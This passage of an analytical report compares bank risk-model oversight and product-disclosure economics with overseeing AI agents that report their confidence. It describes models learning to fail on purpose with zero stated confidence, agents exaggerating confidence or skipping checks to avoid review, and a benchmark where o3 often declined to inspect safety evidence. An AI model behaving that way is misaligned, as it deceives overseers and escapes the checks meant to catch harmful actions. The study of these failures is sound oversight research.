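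The EU is phasing in the floor, which began at 50% in 2025, is 55% in 2026, and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. At 55%, the bank in the example needs only about 1% more capital than it would under its own models alone. *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025) puts the average increase in EU banks' risk charges at 8% by 2033, when the full rules apply. The European Commission promised in July 2026 to propose changes to the floor, and *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that Finnish and Dutch supervisors are resisting the push for relief. The UK starts applying its version of the Basel rules in January 2027, according to *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (Eurofi, 2026).

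The United States' March 2026 proposal would drop the general floor but stop the largest banks from using their own models for most risks other than trading. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported on December 1 that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise the rules. Arnal and Lannoo object most to the part on trading, where a bank could sometimes use the standard figure when it is lower than the model's. The standard figure would then cap the capital the bank needs instead of guarding against too little.

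### What carries over to AI agents

The banks' reports became less accurate when capital was scarce, which is when permission to carry on was worth the most to them. An AI agent that reports honestly when little depends on approval may likewise exaggerate its confidence when a lot does, so an overseer needs to test it under both conditions. A bank supervisor can see when a bank is short of capital and watch it more closely, but an overseer has no comparable accounts showing how much a trained language model stands to gain from approval.

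Legal liability doesn't carry over directly from banks to AI agents. A bank that files false reports risks fines and the loss of its licence, and its managers may also face penalties. An AI agent has no licence, so the law has to hold the company that built or deployed it liable. Even for banks, liability for false statements does little to stop a bank from choosing whichever of two approved methods makes its risk look lower.

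Supervisors also watch the same bank for years and see about 250 results a year, whether the bank's reports were honest or not. An overseer of AI agents may see no results for the actions she stops, and an agent's record may mean little after its developer replaces the underlying model. But unlike a bank supervisor, she can run the same agent on the same case hundreds of times, with and without a reward for approval. The mathematics test in the Confidence Game used this kind of comparison.

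Begley and colleagues suggest comparing each bank's exceptions with the average for all banks in the same quarter, which would help separate under-reporting from a bad market. This is possible because many comparable banks build their own models. AI agents often share an underlying model, so they may all exaggerate their confidence together, and comparing each agent with the average wouldn't reveal it. An overseer could give the same task to agents built on different models, but if they disagreed, she couldn't tell from that alone which one was right.

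She could also copy the output floor by limiting how far a report can lower the assumed risk of an action. Suppose 30% of patches to a payment system fail. With a floor of 72.5%, the overseer would assume a failure risk of at least 21.75%, whatever confidence the agent reported. Under a confidence threshold of 0.8, every such patch would go to a reviewer, including the 70% that would have worked. If only 20% failed, the lowest assumed risk would be 14.5%, and an agent that exaggerated its confidence could still get a bad patch through. The overseer would also have to measure those failure rates without relying on the agent.

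## Training a model to state its confidence, and rewards that teach it to fail

A developer can train an AI model until its estimates score well, whereas a bank supervisor can only react to a bank's estimates. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. If the model has to write a confidence figure next to each answer, the score can depend on both the answer and the figure. A badly chosen scoring rule can teach the model to fail on purpose so that its stated confidence is accurate.

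### Adding confidence to the reward

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The stated confidence has no effect on this reward, so nothing pushes it towards accuracy. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty. Their model, with seven billion parameters, wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence between 0 and 1. Its reward was

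(1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (stated confidence − outcome)².

The researchers trained the model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, after removing some of the passages needed to answer them. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate, was 0.03 with the new reward and 0.37 with the usual one, while accuracy was nearly the same (62% and 63%). Asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number reduced its error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

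### Why a model might fail on purpose

Suppose a developer wants only accurate confidence and trains a model with the Brier penalty alone. If the model has a 60% chance of being right and states 60% confidence, it scores −0.16 when it is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of −0.24. If it instead writes nonsense and states 0% confidence, it scores 0, the best possible score.

Brier's result that forecasters can't game the squared penalty assumes that they can't influence the event they forecast, such as rain. But a model chooses the answer it rates, so it can avoid the penalty by giving a nonsense answer and stating zero confidence in it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

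Damani and colleagues' reward gives an extra point for a right answer, which removes the incentive to fail on purpose. On average, an honest attempt with a chance p of success gains p from the extra point and loses p(1 − p) to the Brier penalty, which leaves p². Whenever the model has any chance of success, this is more than the 0 it would get for a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence. They prove that the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of success.

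The repair can fail if the developer gives calibration more weight. With a weight of 3, the average reward for an honest attempt is p − 3p(1 − p), or 3p² − 2p, which is negative whenever p is below 2/3. Deliberate failure at zero confidence always gets a reward of 0, so it scores higher in those cases. The table shows the average reward for an honest attempt.

| Chance of success | Brier penalty alone | Correctness plus Brier, weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
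|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.32 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

### Which rewards resist the exploit

Tan and colleagues work out in general which rewards resist the exploit. They consider any pair of rewards that depend on the stated confidence c, with f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. Honesty and effort are both optimal if and only if the pair meets three conditions.

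When the stated confidence c rises slightly, the increase in the reward for a right answer and the decrease in the reward for a wrong one must be in the ratio (1 − c) to c. At a confidence of 0.8, the reward for a wrong answer must fall four times as much as the reward for a right one rises. A model that really has an 80% chance of being right then can't expect to gain by stating a higher or lower confidence. As confidence increases, the reward for a right answer, f, must also never fall, and the reward for a wrong answer, g, must never rise.

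The remaining condition, which rules out deliberate failure, is that a right answer must receive at least as high a reward as a wrong one at the lowest confidence the model can state. With a calibration weight of 3, a right answer at zero confidence scores 1 − 3 = −2 and a wrong one scores 0, so the reward does not meet the condition. With a weight of 1, both score 0, which just meets it. The developer needs to check only the lowest confidence because f − g can only increase as confidence rises.

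(The usual reward of 1 or 0 also passes, but only in a weak sense. Honesty is optimal because every other report is equally good.)

The logarithmic score fails the test however large the bonus for a right answer, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as stated confidence approaches zero. Unlimited penalties were an advantage in the approval model because they let the overseer offset an approval prize of any size. Tan and colleagues also study a hybrid reward, which gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Only confident wrong answers can receive an unlimited penalty, so in principle the hybrid keeps the advantage without giving the model a reason to fail.

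Kalai and colleagues suggest instead telling the model a threshold t and giving it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

The two approaches are closely related. A model could be given the same question in many such quizzes, one for each threshold, and answer only where its stated confidence is above the threshold. Tan and colleagues, building on work by two other groups, prove that the average score across the quizzes always resists the exploit. They also prove that every reward that resists it is such an average, apart from fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. Damani and colleagues' reward gives low thresholds more weight, and the hybrid weights all thresholds equally.

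### Where models learned to give up

Damani and colleagues tried some exploitable rewards but did not show that models exploit them on practical datasets. Tan and colleagues found that some models do. They trained three small models, with two to four billion parameters, on up to four datasets: two sets of mathematics problems (BigMath and the harder DeepMath-103K), HotpotQA, and a version of HotpotQA with two passages removed from each question. The table shows how often the model they tested most, Qwen 2.5 3B, answered correctly after training. They tried calibration weights of 1 and 2, but not 3.

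| Accuracy after training (%) | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA | HotpotQA, passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67 | 42 | 66 | 42 |
| Brier penalty only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correctness plus Brier, weight 1 | 67 | 41 | 65 | 42 |
| Correctness plus Brier, weight 2 | 67 | 0 | 65 | 29 |
| Correctness plus log score, weight 1 | 63 | 0 | 65 | 10 |
| Correctness plus log score, weight 0.19 | 67 | 43 | 65 | 42 |

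The weight in the last row is small enough that failing deliberately doesn't increase the model's expected reward at any confidence above about 0.5%, the lowest confidence the model could state.

The models that gave up completely had a calibration error of about 0.005, the lowest for Qwen 2.5 on every dataset. An overseer who checked only calibration would have chosen them. Under a deferral rule, such an agent would send every case to the reviewer with a useless answer. It would do none of the work, though it would never get a bad action approved.

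A model that only partly gives up is harder to spot. In the modified HotpotQA, a third of the questions had only irrelevant passages removed (easy), a third had one of the two relevant passages removed (medium), and a third had both removed (hard). Compared with rewarding correctness alone, a calibration weight of 2 reduced accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions, from 43% to 23% on medium ones and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. A developer could miss this drop if overall accuracy is rising during training for other reasons.

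Tan and colleagues picked three questions to illustrate the behaviour and printed eight responses to each from the end of this training run. On one question, the model always gave the same company name, with a confidence of 60% or 70%. On another, it replied "Unknown" or something similar with zero confidence six times and guessed "Hog" twice. On the third, it gave up all eight times.

When sources are missing, a reader might well prefer "Unknown" to a guess, so some of the "Unknown" answers are faults only because the grader marks them wrong. Developers can deliberately choose a reward that makes abstaining score better than guessing when the model's confidence is below a chosen level. But the drop on easy questions, where all the relevant passages were available, is harder to defend.

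### Where the exploit didn't appear

Models didn't always learn to fail when the reward gave them an incentive to. With a calibration weight of 2, giving up gives a higher expected reward than trying whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Yet on the hard BigMath questions, which Qwen 2.5 answered correctly 32% of the time, accuracy was almost the same as when only correctness was rewarded. Gemma 4 E2B didn't exploit the log score with weight 1 on the modified HotpotQA, and Qwen 3 4B reached 79% accuracy with it on DeepMath, although formatting failures spoiled several of the runs used for comparison.

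Qwen 3 may have learned to give up on the modified HotpotQA questions but not on the DeepMath questions because training can reinforce only what a model happens to try. Before training, it abstained on 13% of the HotpotQA questions and only 3% of the DeepMath questions. This explanation doesn't fit Gemma, which abstained on 22% of the HotpotQA questions before training. Tan and colleagues leave open when the exploit appears.

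Resistant rewards don't guarantee full effort either. On the hard questions in the modified HotpotQA, Qwen 3 abstained 27% of the time before training. Rewarding correctness alone cut this to 6%, but adding the Brier penalty with weight 1 left it at 25%. In theory, when the chance of success is 10%, an honest attempt earns 0.1 on average under the correctness reward but only 0.01 with the Brier penalty. That is still more than abstaining would earn, but the difference may be too small to have much effect in training.

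### Choosing the direction of the errors

An overseer might accept some error in confidence reports if it led to extra reviews rather than bad actions. Tan and colleagues show that rewards can resist the exploit while penalizing overstatement and understatement differently. If a model has a 60% chance of success, the Brier penalty with weight 1 lowers its expected reward by 0.04 whether it reports 80% or 40% instead of 60%. Under the hybrid, reporting 80% lowers the expected reward by about 0.077, and reporting 40% lowers it by about 0.038.

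The next table shows by how many percentage points Qwen 2.5's average confidence exceeded its accuracy. The second row is for a reward designed to be lenient towards overstated confidence.

| | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA | HotpotQA, passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32 | 57 | 33 | 55 |
| Lenient towards overstatement | 18 | 8 | 33 | 23 |
| Correctness plus Brier, weight 1 | 2 | −1 | 12 | 6 |
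| Hybrid | 1 | −3 | 11 | 5 |

The order is as predicted, but the hybrid made little difference compared with the ordinary Brier penalty. On DeepMath, it also reduced accuracy from 42% to 26%. Tan and colleagues suggest that heavy penalties for overconfidence favour low-confidence responses early in training. Those responses are correct less often, so the model has fewer successes to learn from.

A model's confidence can be accurate on average and still be wrong in ways that matter for a deferral rule. On BigMath, the model trained with a Brier penalty of weight 1 was only 2 points overconfident overall, but it was 9 points underconfident on easy questions and 19 points overconfident on hard ones, which are the cases an overseer most wants to catch.

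### New tasks and further training

Calibration learned in training only partly carries over to new tasks. When Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA-trained model on six other question sets, its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21. That was still much better than the untrained model (0.40) and the model trained on correctness alone (0.46). The error of a model trained on mathematics rose from 0.10 to 0.25. The trained models also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error on new tasks is often still high. An overseer who sets a confidence threshold using results from the training tasks would therefore be relying on the wrong figures for other tasks.

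Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trace part of the problem to the confidence figures models give before this training begins. The three models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning adjusts a figure in proportion to how often the model produces it, so a model that almost never produces 0.3 gets almost no training on when to use it.

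When Wang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model with Damani and colleagues' reward, its calibration error fell, but its confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model had mostly shifted its stated confidence among a few high values until the average about matched its success rate. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

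Their remedy is to show the model a wider range of confidence figures first. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target halfway between the success rate for that question and the answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 60% of the answers are right, a right answer gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. The model then learns from equal numbers of examples at each target before reinforcement learning starts. Wang and colleagues report that this improved calibration and better separated right answers from wrong ones with five training methods, at similar accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the Brier reward to use the confidence expressed during a model's reasoning as well as in its final answer.

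Training can also leave a model using the wrong confidence scale. In a few of Tan and colleagues' runs, Qwen 2.5 settled on a confidence of 10 out of 100 while explaining that its answer came directly from a source, probably because it treated the scale as 0 to 10. It kept giving 10 for hundreds of training steps, and the researchers had to repeat the runs. An overseer could catch this kind of error by comparing the number with the explanation.

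A later round of training could undo the gains if it rewards only right answers, because nothing then rewards accurate confidence. Damani and colleagues cite earlier studies in which well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning, and when they trained a model only for correctness, its calibration on new tasks got worse. This evidence is indirect, because those models hadn't learned their calibration from a confidence reward. A developer who adds a confidence reward should measure calibration again after every later stage of training.

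### When the report has other consequences

The proofs that these rewards resist the exploit assume that stated confidence affects nothing except the score. They don't cover a model that also gains by avoiding review. Such a model can still benefit from exaggerating its confidence, as in the approval model.

A trained model mostly repeats what training reinforced, rather than recalculating its reward each time it answers. It might therefore keep reporting its confidence honestly in use if no stage of its training had rewarded it for avoiding review. But in the Confidence Game, changing the prompt was enough to raise a model's stated confidence, so an overseer would need to test a calibrated model under a similar prompt before relying on the confidence it reports.

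Review can also distort training in the opposite direction, if the developer scores the result after the reviewer has corrected it. Suppose any reported confidence below 0.8 triggers a review, and the reviewer fixes every error. A model with a 90% chance of success earns 0.81 on average by reporting honestly and acting alone. If it reports 0.79 instead, the review guarantees success and the model earns about 0.96. It would learn to report confidence just below the threshold and let the reviewer do the checking. The developer can prevent this by scoring the model's own answer before anyone corrects it.

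The score also depends on whatever program or person marks the answers. Tan and colleagues warn that marking errors can carry over into the model's confidence. For a coding agent trained on automatic tests, a well-calibrated confidence of 90% means a 90% chance of passing the tests, and a patch can pass them and still fail in use.

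## Why a duty to act on bad news can discourage looking for it

A model trained to state its confidence accurately can still skip a test that might lower that confidence. Economists have studied this kind of strategic ignorance in product safety, where a firm that must disclose every danger it discovers has less reason to look for dangers.

### Firms that must disclose what they find

American law requires a company testing a new drug to report any side effect that is both serious and unexpected. Rules like this help only if firms know the risks of their products, and learning those risks costs money. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) work out when a duty to disclose can backfire.

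In their model, each firm sells a different product and doesn't know how much harm its product does on average. It can pay for a test to find out, and the test costs some firms less than others. Buyers know how harmful such products tend to be but can't tell whether a particular firm has run its test. To begin with, firms don't have to compensate anyone their products hurt.

If disclosure is mandatory, a firm that tests must publish the result, so buyers take silence to mean that the firm hasn't tested, and they assume the average level of harm. If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and withhold bad ones. Buyers then become suspicious of silence, but they don't assume the worst, because some silent firms haven't tested. A firm with a bad result can pass for one of these.

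Testing is worth more to a firm when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory. The firm can withhold a bad result, and if it doesn't test, it loses sales because buyers suspect it of hiding one.

Polinsky and Shavell give an example in which mandatory disclosure stops all testing. A product causes each buyer harm of either 4 (a 25% chance) or 6 (a 75% chance). Leaving the harm aside, nine in ten potential buyers value the product at 5 and the rest value it at 7. Production costs nothing. Testing costs half the firms 0.2 and the other half 1. The figures below are per potential buyer.

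| | Disclosure mandatory | Disclosure voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit with a test, before paying for it | 0.325 | 0.346 |
| Profit without a test | 0.150 | 0.129 |
| Value of the test to the firm | 0.175 | 0.218 |
| Firms that test | none | half |
| Net benefit to society | 0.150 | 0.163 |

Under the mandatory rule, the test is worth slightly less than the 0.2 it costs, so no firm tests and there is nothing to disclose. Under the voluntary rule, half the firms test, and a quarter of those find the lower harm, publish it and sell to everyone. Buyers never hear about the bad results, but society is still slightly better off.

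Mandatory disclosure can also be the better rule. If the chance of the lower harm is 80%, the firms with cheap tests use them under either rule, but mandatory disclosure lets buyers learn the bad results too, so its net benefit is 0.79 against 0.70. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition for telling which rule is better.

The difference disappears under strict liability, which makes a firm pay for all the harm its product does, however careful it was. Buyers who expect full compensation don't mind how risky the product is, so disclosure no longer affects sales. The firm still has a reason to test, because it can use the result to predict how much compensation it will owe and to set its price. Under negligence liability, a firm pays only if it took too little care in making the product, so firms take just enough care to avoid paying. Buyers then bear the harm again, and the disclosure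 rule matters as before.

### A check that an honest agent would rather skip

An honest agent under a deferral rule is in much the same position as a firm under mandatory disclosure, because both must report any bad news they find.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the agent's confidence is 0.85. One more check would raise its confidence to 0.95 with probability 0.75, or cut it to 0.55 with probability 0.25. The agent is certain to proceed if it skips the check, but has only a 75% chance of proceeding if it runs the check.

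The overseer would want the agent to check. With a loss of 1 for each review and 5 for each error, her expected loss is 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 if the agent acts at 0.85 confidence without checking. If it checks first, her expected loss is 0.75 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.1875 from errors plus 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 from reviews, or 0.4375 in total. The whole reduction comes from the cases with a bad result, where a review with a loss of 1 replaces an action with an expected loss of 2.25.

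This agent has a stronger reason to avoid the truth than the firms do. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm would accept a free test even under mandatory disclosure, because the possible gain from good news outweighs the possible loss from bad. An agent that already has permission gains nothing more from good news, so it would turn down even a free check. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) is closer to the agent's case. It studies sellers who can test for free and concludes that only mandatory disclosure can keep them from testing and disclosing.

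A proper scoring rule gives the agent some reason to look, because better-informed forecasts score better. Under the Brier score, running the check cuts an honest agent's average penalty from 0.1275 to 0.0975, but it also lowers the agent's chance of approval by a quarter. In the approval model, the agent does better by skipping the check whenever the prize ratio is above 0.12.

An agent willing to lie can run the check, report good news accurately and claim 0.8 confidence after bad news. It still always proceeds, and its average penalty is about 0.113, lower than if it had skipped the check. An overseer who makes an agent honest without reducing what it gains from approval may therefore give it a reason to skip the check. Her expected loss is 0.75 whether the agent skips the check or lies about the result, but an agent that lies may at least leave the bad result in a log.

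### When the agent starts below the threshold

Below the threshold, the incentive reverses. Suppose the agent's confidence is 0.70 and a check would move it to 0.90 or 0.50 with equal probability. The agent can't proceed without the check, so it has good reason to run it, and the overseer benefits too.

| Confidence before the check | How often the agent proceeds without it | How often it proceeds with it | Overseer's cost without it | Overseer's cost with it |
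|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | always | 75% | 0.75 | 0.4375 |
| 0.70 | never | 50% | 1 | 0.75 |

An agent that follows these incentives investigates while its confidence is below the threshold and stops as soon as its confidence is above it. Its confidence reports can all be calibrated, but many will be just above the threshold, and the agent will leave useful checks undone.

The overseer could look for this pattern. A check is worth about as much to her when the agent's confidence is 0.81 as when it is 0.79, so a sharp drop in checking between the two is suspicious. As with reports that cluster at the threshold, she could then move the threshold and see whether the drop moves with it. An agent that is merely careless should skip about as many checks on both sides of the threshold.

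### People who choose not to look

The best-known evidence that people avoid inconvenient facts comes from *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). One participant, called the dictator, chose how to pay herself and a stranger. Option A gave her $6 and the stranger $1, while option B gave them $5 each. 74% of dictators chose B, the fair option, according to *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013).

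In another version, there was an even chance that the stranger's payments were swapped, so that A paid the stranger $5 and B paid $1. The dictator could find out for free by clicking a button. Of these dictators, 44% didn't click, and 86% of that group took the $6. Among those who clicked and found that A would pay the stranger less, only 25% chose it. A dictator who cared only about who got how much would have clicked unless the information couldn't change their choice. The share who didn't click was much larger than the 26% who chose selfishly in the version where they knew the payments.

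Later studies support this result. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed it in a double-blind experiment. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) pooled 14 studies that used the same game and found that 45% of 3,332 participants avoided looking, though the rate ranged from 16% to 73%. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a broader meta-analysis, found that 40% of 6,531 participants did so. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it.

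Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, explain this as a way to protect one's self-image. A person who takes the money after learning that it hurts someone has to see herself as selfish. If she doesn't look, she can still believe that she would have behaved well had she known. Choosing not to look reflects somewhat badly on her, but less badly than knowingly doing harm.

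Their experiments support this explanation. When dictators could click before choosing, 54% stayed ignorant. When they first had to state their choice for each possible case and could click only afterwards, 26% stayed ignorant. The information was useless by then, but ignorance no longer gave them an excuse. In another experiment, 12% of dictators paid €0.50 to avoid finding out. Recipients also judged a selfish choice less harshly if the dictator had stayed ignorant.

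Self-image probably explains only part of the behaviour. For *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (2021), Exley and Kessler ran versions of the game with 4,626 people. In one version, the dictator's payment went to somebody else, so she had no selfishness to hide, but many dictators still didn't look. Exley and Kessler conclude that image concerns account for at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance.

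Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, had the same people make several kinds of decision. When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 22.5% stayed ignorant, compared with 20.4% when they divided it between two charities. Only about 21% of the decisions not to look in the first situation fitted a pattern of strategic avoidance. Others looked more like inattention or reluctance to face a difficult choice.

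An overseer should therefore be slow to infer a motive from a skipped check. These figures also don't predict how often an AI agent would skip one. A language model may have no self-image to protect, and whether models avoid evidence has to be tested on models. On the other hand, only her conscience could stop an informed dictator from taking the $6, whereas a deferral rule would take away an agent's permission to proceed if it found bad news.

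### Making the check compulsory

The most obvious remedy is to require the check before the agent reports its confidence, or to have software run it automatically. A milder version is to run the check by default but let the agent cancel it. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment in which the share of people who stayed ignorant fell sharply when the default changed from not looking to looking.

Polinsky and Shavell note that mandatory disclosure would have no drawback if regulators could control testing perfectly. But regulators don't know enough to do that. The American rules that Polinsky and Shavell cite require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and don't require any test of how long the cables last. Mattress manufacturers have to test how their products resist a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic.

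Compulsory checks can also be wasteful. In the example, the check reduces the overseer's average loss by 0.3125, so she shouldn't require it if carrying it out would add more than that to her loss. A blanket requirement would also cover cases where no result could change the decision.

If the overseer requires a check but lets the agent choose it, the agent can pick one that does her little good. At 0.85, it could choose a test whose worst result would leave its confidence at 0.81. At 0.70, its ideal test would be one it passes 87.5% of the time. A pass would raise its confidence to 0.8, and a failure would show that the action was certain to go wrong. On average, the overseer does equally well whether the agent acts at 0.8 or calls for a review, so this test doesn't benefit her.

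In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) find that sellers who choose their own tests tend to prefer simple pass-or-fail certificates, and that a higher standard can make the certificates more informative. A higher confidence threshold can do the same for an agent's tests. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent with 0.70 confidence could pass its ideal test at most 78% of the time, and the overseer's average loss would fall from 1 to 0.61.

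The higher threshold would also solve the original problem, because an agent at 0.85 would need the check to get permission. But if no further check was available, the overseer would lose 1 by reviewing an action with an expected loss of only 0.75. And an agent at 0.92 would now have a reason not to look instead.

### Treating a missing check as a failed one

The overseer could instead assume that the agent has failed any available check it hasn't run. In the example, she would treat its confidence as 0.55 until it ran the check. Skipping the check would then guarantee a review, while running it would give the agent a 75% chance of proceeding.

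Suspicion of silence can have the same effect in a market if everyone knows that sellers know the quality of their own goods. The silent seller with the best goods reveals their quality so that buyers won't assume they are average, then the next best does the same, until only those with the worst goods stay silent. Polinsky and Shavell point out that this process breaks down when some sellers don't know the quality of their goods, because buyers can't tell them from sellers who are hiding bad news. An overseer with a reliable log of the agent's commands doesn't have this difficulty, because she can see whether the agent ran the check.

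Courts can also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Executives of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting fraud, argued at their trial that they hadn't known about it. Grossman and van der Weele recount that the executives had told the company's lawyers not to look into its accounts. The judge told jurors they could find that a defendant knew a fact if he had "deliberately closed his eyes to what would otherwise have been obvious". Jurors had to decide whether the ignorance was deliberate, which the experiments suggest is hard to judge. An overseer can avoid having to make that judgment by counting every missing check as a failure.

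Her rule will therefore also catch agents that have a good reason for not running the check. The test server may be down, or the repair may be too urgent to wait. If the agent at 0.85 can't run the check, sending the case to review gives the overseer a loss of 1 instead of 0.75. She also has to decide which checks count as available. Someone could run an almost unlimited number of tests on a software patch, and if she counted them all, no patch would go ahead without review.

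### Charging for harm, whatever the agent knew

An overseer could copy strict liability by penalising the agent for every failure, whether or not the agent predicted it. Suppose the agent loses 5 each time an action goes wrong. After a bad check result, the agent would lose an average of 2.25 in penalties by going ahead. If approval is worth less than that to the agent, it does better by being stopped, so it gains from running the check.

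Penalising the agent only for harm it knew was likely would instead discourage it from checking. An honest agent under a deferral rule never goes ahead after a bad result, so it would never be penalised, even if it skipped the check and caused harm. Overseers could easily create this incentive by asking what the agent knew when they investigate an accident. The recipients in Grossman and van der Weele's experiment were likewise more forgiving of ignorance.

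Strict penalties work only if the harm comes to light and somebody can trace it to the action. A flaw that causes trouble two years later won't affect the agent's training. An agent penalized for failures but not for reviews will also ask for too many reviews. At 0.85 confidence, it would rather hand the case over if it values approval at less than 0.75, although the overseer would prefer it to act. Outside training, the penalties have to fall on the agent's developer or operator, who may not be able to pay for a very large loss.

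Polinsky and Shavell's result also carries over only if compensation is complete. Their buyers can ignore the risk because they expect full compensation for any loss. An overseer who could permanently lose customer records would still want to know the risk beforehand.

### Checks the overseer doesn't know about

An agent that has spent hours in a codebase may know about a test environment that the overseer has never heard of, so she can't require a check there or notice that one is missing. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) studies a similar problem in a market where some consumers don't realise a product might have harmful effects. The more of these consumers there are, the less likely the firm is to disclose the effects, because people who don't know about a risk don't become suspicious when a firm says nothing about it.

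The overseer could ask the agent to list the available checks, but an agent with confidence of 0.85 would have a reason to leave out any that might lower it. She would probably get a fuller list by asking before the agent had estimated its chances, or by asking a separate agent that gains nothing from approval. Strict penalties don't require a list, because they give the agent a reason to use any check it knows about. They would be most useful where the overseer knows little about the available checks but can reliably tell when an action has gone wrong.

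## Do language models look for safety evidence before acting?

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested whether language models avoid bad news by giving four of them a chance to look for problems before launching a product. In one part of its benchmark, SAFE, a bad finding forces the model to fix the problem first and may cancel the launch. This is close to a deferral rule, and under it one of the four models usually chose not to look.

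### Inspect or skip

Each scenario gives the model a professional role and a system to launch. For example, a clinical director about to launch an emergency triage assistant can first inspect a validation report. If the model skips the report, the launch goes ahead immediately. If it inspects the report, it reads a finding and then halts the launch, proceeds, or proceeds after a partial fix. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed one loses 150, and halting scores 0.

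The other professional domains are financial fraud, content moderation, cybersecurity and drug discovery. Within each domain, Tafveez varied the stated chance of a problem (three levels), how serious such problems usually are (four), what the model must accept to see the evidence (five) and how the prompt describes the evidence (three). This gives 900 scenarios across all domains, and Tafveez ran each model on each scenario five times. The table shows how often the models inspected when the prompt offered them a named report.

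| Inspection rate (%) | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 96.3 | 72.3 | 68.4 | 48.3 |
| Problems usually negligible | 85 | 51 | 39 | 15 |
| Problems usually severe | near 100 | 98 | near 100 | 89 |
| 10% chance of a problem | near 100 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 70% chance of a problem | near 100 | 81 | 74 | 53 |

Reading more of the reports isn't always better. The negligible problems are documentation errors that need no fix, so reading about them shouldn't change anyone's decision, and it was reasonable for o3 to skip most of those reports. The effect of severity is also hard to interpret at the top of the scale, because the most severe problem is bias against a protected group, which brings legal trouble, while the milder ones only make the system less accurate.

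The models inspected less often as the points they had to give up for the report rose from 0 to 60, though Opus still inspected nearly every time. The severity of a possible problem affected their choices much more than its stated probability. Tafveez finds this notable because the models nearly always explained their choices by weighing expected gains against losses.

But a model that maximised its points might not have responded much more to the chance of a problem. Suppose problems at the two higher severity levels always make a launch fail, and milder ones never do. Catching a serious problem then saves 150 points, so the report is worth 15 points when the chance of a problem is 10% and 105 points when it is 70%. That difference changes the decision only if requesting the report deducts 30 or 60 points and the problems are serious. Over the whole benchmark, such a model's inspection rate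 would rise by only 20 to 25 percentage points, compared with 13 to 21 for the three models whose rates had room to rise.

The models mostly responded sensibly to what they found. When a finding warranted a halt, o3 halted 88% of the time, GPT-5.5 94%, and the two Claude models always. They were vaguer about partial fixes. When GPT-5.5 and o3 chose one, more than 90% of their explanations named no concrete step.

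### When a bad finding could cancel the launch

Tafveez then ran a smaller experiment on 50 scenarios. Some were chosen because models had inspected less in them before, so the rates aren't typical of the whole benchmark. The evidence was a set of old project records, and reading them deducted either 60 points or none. In some versions, a bad finding had no automatic consequence. In others, the model was required to address the problem before launch, and some of these versions also warned that doing so might delay or cancel the project.

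| Inspection rate (%) | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no duty | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Free, duty and cancellation warning | 100 | 90 | 100 | 40 |
| 60 points, no duty | 72 | 32 | 33 | 18 |

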